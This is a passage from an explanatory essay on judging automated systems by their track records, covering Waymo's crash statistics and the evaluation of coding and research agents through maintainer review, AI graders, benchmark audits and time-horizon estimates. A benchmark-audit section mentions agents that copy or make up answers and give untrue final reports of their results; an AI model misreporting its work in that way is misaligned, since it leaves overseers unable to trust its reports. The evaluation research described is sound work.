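Kalra and Paddock's paper led safety engineers to argue over whether crashes could be used as a stand-in for deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes because seat belts and airbags would still keep many of them from being fatal in a driverless car. Thomas (2016) replied that this works only if the driverless fleet meets the same conditions as the human-driven fleet, and equally often.

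Waymo's record now allows a partial test. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about 10 serious ones. It had three, and a count that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Estimating serious crashes from injury crashes would therefore have made Waymo look more dangerous than it was.

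The likely reason is Waymo's different mix of crashes. Rear-end collisions make up 48% of its injury crashes but only 17% of those expected with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Better driving can prevent most crashes into the vehicle ahead, but fewer of those in which the car is hit from behind.

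This is encouraging about deaths, but it also shows that the ratio of minor to severe crashes among human drivers does not hold for a different kind of driver. For a system that avoids minor crashes but occasionally fails at high speed, the human ratio could underestimate deaths. Waymo obtained some direct evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and putting its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because human drivers had caused these crashes, the simulations could not reveal new kinds of fatal error by the software.

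### How fair the comparison is

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary city streets and excludes freeways from both sets of figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's researchers adjust the human figures for the parts of each city where the cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes, but they cannot adjust for the time of day. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The record is therefore weak evidence about driving on freeways or in a northern winter.

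The results also vary between cities. IIHS found that driverless cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes over different periods, and the adjustment for dense streets may explain part of the gap.

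Correcting for unreported human crashes accounts for only a small part of Waymo's measured advantage in injury crashes. US officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for them. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human figures for airbags and serious injuries, which probably makes its advantage on those outcomes look smaller than it is.

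Empty cars are a harder problem, because a robotaxi with nobody inside has no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes. Empty seats also don't easily explain its 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians.

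Choosing which human drivers to use as the baseline is harder. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right baseline for asking what happens when robotaxis replace typical driving, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful driver needs a stricter one. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but it covered only about one million driverless Waymo miles. Swiss Re's researchers used owners of recent cars with modern safety features, and Waymo's reductions in claims hardly changed (86% for property damage and 90% for injury).

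Nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, but we can estimate a rough limit. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Without those crashes, the human death rate would have been a little under half as high, and showing that driverless cars match that rate would take about 590 million miles without a death. If the same shares apply to serious injuries, the expected number over Waymo's distance falls from 58 to about 27, still far above Waymo's three.

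### What software updates do to the record

Waymo pools all its driverless miles into one record, although it has changed its software and hardware many times. The company argues that splitting the record would leave too little data in each part, and that recent miles dominate the total. About 100 million of the 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026. Forecasting tournaments also have records that remain after the model that produced them has been replaced, but a pooled driving record can also hide a bad update behind years of good results.

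Such an update would show up sooner in common kinds of crash than in rare ones. Suppose a new release doubles the rate of every kind of crash. At Waymo's 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month, the increase would probably show up in injury crashes within a month, after about 15 million miles. In serious-injury crashes, it would take about 900 million miles, or more than four years. Minor crashes are more useful for comparing one release with the last than for comparing a car with human drivers, because the reporting rules and routes stay much the same between releases.

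Waymo approves new software by testing each release against set criteria, and uses its public crash record afterwards to check that process. The record is therefore evidence about how the company tests releases as well as about the cars. It supports trust in a new release only if the testing remains as strict as it was for earlier ones.

### Faults that a good average can hide

Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag crashes combines very different results for different types of crash. At intersections, its cars had 12 such crashes where human drivers would have had an estimated 241. In head-on collisions, they had 9 where human drivers would have had an estimated 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

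A narrower fault would not be noticeable in the overall crash rate. Suppose the cars mishandle a situation that takes up one mile in 10,000, and have injury crashes there at 50 times the average human rate. Over Waymo's whole distance, this would cause about five injury crashes. Without them, the overall reduction would be 83% instead of 82%.

Some faults hardly appear in crash figures, because a car that goes where it shouldn't often hits nothing. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) links to a report that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so its percentages would have been the same however often this happened. Waymo's safe miles on city streets were no evidence that the cars could recognise a closed freeway lane.

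The size of the recall also shows that robotaxis sharing software, unlike human drivers, can all misread a construction zone because of the same fault. Thousands of these cars therefore provide much less independent evidence about that situation than thousands of human drivers would. If someone notices the fault, a single software change can correct it in every car.

To find such faults, people have to look at individual incidents. IIHS explains that the government set up the federal crash database mainly to track defects and enforce recalls, and that it is poorly suited to comparing crash rates. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and of the companies in the study only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so the researchers could not calculate rates for its competitors. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

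## Expert review of work by coding and research agents

Most office and research work never leads to an event that shows whether it was right, as a crash can for driving. Code can return the correct answer and still be so badly written that the next programmer replaces it. A research idea can look promising for months before anyone tries it. A track record for such work has to rely on expert judgments, or on automated scores used in their place.

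Programming offers the best evidence on how well automated tests and expert review agree, because most large software projects use both. A programmer or an AI agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request. Automated tests check that the code works, and the programmers responsible for the project, called maintainers, decide whether to merge the change into the main version.

### Code that passes its tests

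In August 2025 METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, compared test results with human judgment on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks, and METR ran the agent's code against tests that the human programmers had written and the agent could not see. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged whether a maintainer could merge them without substantial extra work.

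The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 pull requests was ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, so the agent had still done a good part of the work.

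None of the four solutions that passed the tests was mergeable, but with so few solutions, the true share of mergeable code among those that pass could still be as high as 53%. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the code, and they were not the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study that avoided both problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgments.

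Both studies are now out of date as measurements of what agents can do. The newest model in the second was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments may be smaller for today's agents, but showing this would require new reviews by maintainers.

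Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests for one particular fix, which can fail other correct solutions. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes across 27 tasks and found valid code on only one task, so the tests' errors on this benchmark mostly favoured the agents.

### How consistent the maintainers are

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. An agent that wrote equally good code would presumably also have scored about 68%. Disagreement between physicians limits Doctronic's agreement rate in Utah in the same way. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34% becomes 50%.

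The corrected figure of 50% is imprecise because the 68% comes from only 47 changes. The 95% range for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept bad code. If they accept one bad change in ten, the corrected figure is (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%.

Some of the rejections may have been correct, because a project's standards can rise over the years. Many were probably about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR counted every change above that mark as a success, the agents' scores were still about half of what the tests implied.

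In ordinary work, reviewers often know or suspect that an AI wrote the code, and many of them hold it to a different standard. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. About 65% started with less trust in AI-written changes than in human ones. If some doubt remained after review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human one. For AI-written changes, they also relied less on the author's track record and more on the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. That makes sense if the track record belongs to a person who has only recently started using the model that wrote the code.

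The rate at which maintainers merge agents' changes in everyday work therefore reflects suspicion of AI as well as the quality of the changes. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined changes that maintainers had dismissed as worthless AI output. Most maintainers gave no reason, and the reasons others gave ranged from code that failed to build to a feeling that it looked like AI. Rejections based on that feeling provide little evidence about the agent's work.

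### OpenAI's figures for research tasks

Research agents have far more scores than METR's, but the scores rest on weaker evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its researchers' coding agents finish their tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

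Software made these estimates, at least in the version of the method that OpenAI has described in detail. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that an AI classifier examined the agents' sessions and judged whether each had succeeded. It sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. The published rates left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated the method for its November report, so the two reports' figures are not directly comparable.

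Leaving out uncertain cases can change the measured success rate a great deal. Suppose a classifier could not classify 30% of tasks and counted 46% of the rest as successes. The true rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 32%, if all the unclassified tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. The unclassified tasks are unlikely to be typical, because a clear success is easier to recognise than an analysis that may or may not be right.

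The rise since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. At the two rates above, a team that split its tasks evenly between monitoring and serving code would see 52% of them succeed. If four in every five tasks were monitoring tasks, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agent. The separate rates for each kind of work are more useful than the average for deciding what to delegate.

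Finishing a task is also a lower standard than doing it well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment in interviews and complained about "AI slop". A classifier that checks only whether a task was completed would miss much of what they disliked.

### Agents and benchmarks as graders

Another copy of the same model is the cheapest reviewer of an agent's work, but a poor one. In the programming study mentioned earlier, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, the reviewing models were badly overconfident (Gemini predicted 77% success when 22% succeeded). Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct, but the three models could also barely tell good solutions from bad ones, scoring between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did slightly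 better, at 0.53 to 0.64, when they predicted success before anyone had written any code, although the difference could be due to chance. One explanation is that a plausible-looking solution reassures a reviewer that would otherwise have thought harder about the task.

Asking several models does not necessarily help, because models that make the same mistakes provide little more evidence than one. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a solution would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers instead told the models to look for bugs in the finished code, the three agreed in only 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

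Benchmark results may deserve a second look even when the grader is an ordinary program. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, an October 2026 paper from the company Centific, audited recorded passes on two benchmarks. The audit asked four questions about each pass:

1. Does the benchmark's grader reach the same verdict when it runs again on the saved output?
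2. Can the answer be traced to work that the agent did, rather than to a value it copied or made up?
3. Is the agent's own final report of the result true?
4. Does the agent get the same grade (pass, partial or fail) when it runs the task five times?

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, only 19 of 84 passes met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, 76 of 180 passes did.

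Many of the other passes may still have been correct. The audit failed any pass whose grader it could not run again, and on Terminal-Bench the most common problem was instability, which affected 68 passes. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of passing four more times in a row, so about a third of its passes on such tasks would fail the fourth test. The 42% on Terminal-Bench is therefore a good reason not to treat a single pass as proof that an agent can do a task reliably, but it is not an estimate of how often the agents were right.

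The audit also misses answers that have no work behind them. It caught 36 of 38 when the researchers planted correct answers without any work, but only 2 of 45 when they had a program write the planted answer. Its stability test also gives inconsistent results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed grade on 25% of tasks in one set of repeated runs and on 46% in another.

### Research ideas before and after the work

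Experts often have to judge research before anyone has done it. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers who study language technology. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated these alongside ideas from a language model without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel, with an average score of 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas.

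*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a second experiment by the same researchers, tested whether such ratings changed once the ideas were carried out. AI and human ideas were randomly assigned to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their early lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. Because there were only 43 projects, the evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead is stronger than the evidence that the human ideas overtook them.

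Early scores can be too high and still be useful. If every idea lost one point once someone had tried it, reviewers could subtract a point in advance and the ranking would stay the same. Here, the AI's ideas lost more than the human ones, so reviewers who had learned from years of human proposals how much to discount a promising idea would have discounted the AI's too little. The finished papers also let reviewers judge things a proposal cannot contain, such as whether the method beat existing ones in a fair experiment.

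The same problem could affect code. Maintainers decide whether to merge code early, and their decision can't show whether it will cause a fault next year. If AI-written code has different hidden faults from human code, maintainers' instincts may be less reliable for judging it.

An organisation that wants to know how reliable its early verdicts are has to follow some projects to completion. It should choose them at random and include proposals that reviewers disliked, or it will miss good ideas they turned down. This is labour-intensive. The 43 projects took at least 4,300 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, not counting the reviewing.

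### When output outruns review

Agents can now produce work faster than people can score it. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Agents that speed up AI research could make checking a similar burden, because faster work at one stage moves the bottleneck to later stages such as testing.

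Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that open pull requests at Apache DataFusion, a data-processing project, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to treat the effort of preparing a change as evidence of the author's commitment, but that no longer works when a short prompt is enough to produce one. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that when a newcomer submits AI-written code, practitioners now give more weight to whether that person takes part in the review than to reputation alone.

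Automated reviewers have not removed the backlog. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) examines projects that adopted GitHub's AI code reviewer in 2025. The tool made reviewing human changes more efficient, but it also attracted more submissions, and changes from bots took longer to review and merge. Maintainers ended up with more work overall.

An agent's track record can be accurate even when reviewers have a backlog, but this depends on how they choose which results to score. Suppose an agent delivers 100 results a week. Half are simple, take 10 minutes to check and are right 90% of the time. The other half are difficult, take an hour to check and are right 40% of the time. The agent's true success rate is 65%, and scoring everything would take about 58 hours. A reviewer who has 20 hours and starts with the simple results will score all 50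 of them and 11 difficult ones, and will record a success rate of about 81%. If the reviewer instead scores about 34 results chosen at random, which takes about the same time, the recorded rate will average 65%.

### Correcting many cheap scores with a few expert verdicts

A random sample of 34 gives only a rough estimate. Automated scores cover far more work but may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, showed how to combine the two. An evaluator scores a large set of results automatically, has experts judge a small random sample that the automated grader also scores, and uses the sample to measure the grader's average error:

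estimate = average automated score on the large set + average of (expert verdict − automated score) on the sample

Suppose an automated grader passes 6,000 of 10,000 results, or 60%. Experts then review another 200, drawn at random from the same work, with these results:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 104 | 24 | 128 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 68 | 72 |
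| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The grader passed 128 of the 200 and the experts accepted 108, so the grader's pass rate was 10 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from its 60% pass rate on the large set gives a corrected estimate of 50%. The experts' verdicts alone would have given 54%, because the sample happened to contain slightly more good work than the large set.

The combined estimate is also more precise. Its variance is the variance of the automated scores divided by 10,000, plus the variance of the differences divided by 200:

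0.24 ÷ 10,000 + 0.13 ÷ 200 = 0.00067

The standard error is the square root of this, or 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of 45% to 55%. The 200 expert verdicts alone would give a range of 47% to 61%. Without the automated scores, the experts would have to review about 370 results instead of 200 to match the precision of the combined estimate.

The number of expert verdicts saved depends on how well the grader predicts them. With a poor grader, the basic method can even be less precise than using the expert verdicts alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving a poor grader's scores less weight. If the automated scores are plentiful and their correlation with the experts' verdicts is ρ, then combining them with n expert verdicts gives about the same precision as n ÷ (1 − ρ²) expert verdicts alone. For 200 verdicts, that is equivalent to about 1,050 at a correlation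 of 0.9, 267 at 0.5 and 202 at 0.1. An agent whose reviews of its own code are close to chance would therefore save almost no expert review.

The method corrects the grader towards the experts' verdicts, so any error the experts share remains. If METR's maintainers supplied the sample, the method would estimate how often those maintainers would merge a change, and the estimate would reflect their tendency to reject a third of the human changes that projects had accepted. The method also gives an average rather than a verdict on any single result. A laboratory that wanted to correct separate success rates for monitoring and for serving code would need a sample of expert verdicts for each. It would also need new samples whenever it changed the model, because a new model may make mistakes that the grader misses more often.

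## Whether success on past tasks predicts success on new ones

Users often want to know how an agent will do on jobs that are longer or harder than those it was scored on, or of a kind that nobody has scored yet. Doctronic's founders faced this question when they relied on urgent-care results to justify renewing prescriptions. Most people answer it by intuition. Experiments have measured the errors that result, and statistical models can partly avoid them.

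### How people generalize from an AI's results

When a colleague fails at simple arithmetic, most people conclude that she is weak at mathematics in general. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI the same way. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The adults answered 67% correctly on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly. ChatGPT failed about one problem in five at every level of human difficulty, including the problems that most people found easy.

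One group of 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems. Their estimates fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to about 65% for the hardest. The researchers then revealed ChatGPT's result on another problem and asked participants to revise an estimate. A success raised estimates more when the revealed problem was hard for humans, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy. When the share of adults who got the revealed problem wrong was 50 percentage points higher, estimates rose about 8 points more after a success and fell about 4 points less after a failure.

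Such beliefs can lead people to give an AI too much work as well as too little. In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between assigning a problem to a person and assigning it to an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time whether problems were easy or hard for humans, while people succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI, which would have solved 72% of an equal mix, compared with 66% if the AI did everything. But anyone who sees an AI outperform people on hard problems will be tempted to conclude that it is also better at easy ones.

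When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it all the work. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best split rose from 55% to 73%. The human manner evidently encouraged people to expect a human pattern of strengths. Some of the remaining mistakes may have come from seeing too few results. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 66% and 78% takes about 220 results for each worker, and participants saw 30 results on easy problems in total. They also saw only the results of the worker they had picked, so someone who always gave the easy problems to the AI never learned how well people did on them.

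Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install one would be a reasonable mistake, and advice on baby food would be an unreasonable one. Although other parents had rated the paired answers as equally useless, the unreasonable mistakes lowered participants' belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of participants who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use the chatbot, so the evidence on actual use is thin. Parents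 rated a large majority of the chatbot's answers as highly useful, so an odd mistake was a poor reason to give up on it.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from one subject to another. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 sets that ranged from law to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes were fairly consistent, and a small language model trained on the examples could predict whether a new pair would lead to a change.

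The researchers then used that small model in place of human judges and compared its predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight language models. GPT-4 scored best of the eight for a user who relies on any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right, but worst for a user who requires 99%, as one might for medical advice. The scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the ranking there means little. How low they all are matters more, because at that threshold the score depends almost entirely on how strongly people doubt wrong answers. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the smaller models, but scores this low mean that people would have given a typical wrong answer from any of the eight about a 60% chance of being right.

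All eight models are long out of date, but the problem could arise with any model. Vafa and colleagues describe two models that can do arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it succeed at multivariable calculus will probably trust it with single-variable calculus too, and will get more wrong answers than a user of the weaker model.

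### Ability and difficulty

Exam designers also infer ability from successes on hard questions and failures on easy ones. Their method, item response theory, places test-takers and questions on a single scale. In its simplest form, a test-taker of ability a succeeds on a task of difficulty d with probability:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The table compares agents of ability 1 and ability 2:

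| Task difficulty | Agent of ability 1 | Agent of ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 98% |
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% |

A user who has seen the weaker agent succeed on 95% of easy tasks could greatly overestimate its success rate on hard ones, which is only 12%. The two agents are also harder to tell apart on easy tasks. By the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing them takes about 570 scored tasks per agent at difficulty −2, but only about 70 at difficulty 1.

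Under the same model, a record on easy tasks gives only a rough prediction of success on hard ones. A scored task provides information in proportion to P × (1 − P), which is largest when the agent has an even chance of success. For an agent of ability 1, this is 0.25 at difficulty 1 and 0.045 at difficulty −2. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 ÷ √(n × P × (1 − P)), so 200 tasks at difficulty −2 put the ability between about 0.35 and 1.65. The agent's success rate at difficulty 3 could then be from 7% to 21%. About 36 tasks at difficulty 1 would estimate the ability just as precisely.

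These calculations assume that the tasks' difficulty ratings are right for the agent. Statisticians usually estimate difficulty from the results of many test-takers on the same tasks, counting a task as hard if most test-takers fail it. The participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments reasoned much as item response theory recommends, but they used a scale of human difficulty that was unrelated to ChatGPT's results.

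### Predicting success from what a task demands

Past results can't be used to estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has tried. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by their content instead. It defines 18 scales, each for a different demand that a task can make, with written instructions that people can follow and a language model can apply to thousands of tasks. Another scale measures how hard it is to guess the right answer. An agent's past results are used to estimate its ability on each scale, and a statistical model called an assessor uses a new task's ratings to predict whether the agent will succeed.

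Unlike a single difficulty score, the method can represent an agent with uneven skills. A legal question might need a lot of specialist knowledge but little reasoning, and a logic puzzle the reverse. Of two agents with the same average score, one could do well only on the legal question and the other only on the puzzle. The paper reports high predictive power both for new questions of familiar kinds and for whole tasks and benchmarks that the assessor had not seen. Predictions for unfamiliar tasks require the stronger assumption that the 18 scales cover whatever makes the new work hard. An agent with abilities well above every rated demand could still fail because an office's filing system is confusing.

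### METR's time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that had maintainers review AI-written code, predicts an agent's success on a task solely from how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes, and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

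The method is item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. A note by METR (2026) gives the formula, which for an agent with horizon h and a task of length t amounts to:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. In March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. With those values, the formula gives:

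| Time the task takes a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a model with a long 50% horizon can still fail often on short tasks. A user who needs 99% reliability would have to limit this model to tasks of about 20 seconds, though that figure stretches the formula too far to be taken literally. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation publishes no 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

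Estimates of the best models' horizons are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The suite of about 230 tasks contained few long ones and none longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Leaving out the 34 public tasks cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done very well on four research-engineering tasks among them. When METR enlarged the suite in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

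The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of which jobs a particular model can do.

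Tasks that take humans longer are not always harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those METR tested.

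Even where task length predicts an agent's average success rate well, it doesn't explain most of the variation between individual tasks. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only the length would predict 50% each time and get a Brier score of 0.25. Also knowing which third each task belonged to would lower the score to about 0.08, assuming even chances on the mixed tasks.

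Repeating the same task therefore adds little to a general record. If GPT-5's success rates on the three groups were 100%, 0% and 50%, the correlation between two runs of the same task would be about 0.67. METR makes six runs of each task, and by the formula used for hurricane forecasts, those six would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent runs. Nguyen and Fithian see the same pattern across the whole data set. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. But for work that recurs in much the same form, such as a weekly report, a few scored runs of the task itself will predict the next one better than the agent's horizon does.

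### General ability and uneven skill

There is good evidence that an agent's skills rise and fall together to some extent, which would make success at one kind of work some evidence about other kinds. The research group Epoch AI uses item response theory to merge many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR also tested its formula by hiding a whole family of similar tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the hidden results. The best of the many versions it tried gave every model the same slope, so models differed only in their horizon. Nguyen and Fithian improved on that version's predictions while keeping a single ability number for each model.

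That success comes from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found similar rates of improvement in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study which found that human time poorly predicted success at understanding videos, and another group that found something similar for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

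AI performance is similarly uneven on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

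Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between benchmarks and everyday work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figure is extrapolated from Epoch's index, and the OpenAI figure relies on success rates estimated by an AI classifier, so the ratios could be far off. A gap this large would still be hard to explain by measurement error alone.

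The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a general ability can predict which of two agents will do better at a new kind of work without predicting how well either will do. Suppose video tasks are much harder for every model than programming tasks of the same length. The model with the longest software horizon will probably still be the best at video, but it will do worse on four-hour video tasks than on four-hour programming tasks. A general score is a reasonable way to choose which agent to try, but deciding how far to trust that agent with unchecked work requires knowing its success rate on that kind of work.

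### When to keep separate records

A pooled record is misleading for any type of task that differs much from the average. Separate records avoid this problem, but each contains fewer scored tasks. Suppose an agent's overall success rate is p, and its true rates for different types of task have a standard deviation of τ around it. The pooled rate will typically miss the rate for one type by about τ, while a separate record of n tasks will miss it by about √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). The separate record is the more accurate of the two when:

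n > p(1 − p) ÷ τ²

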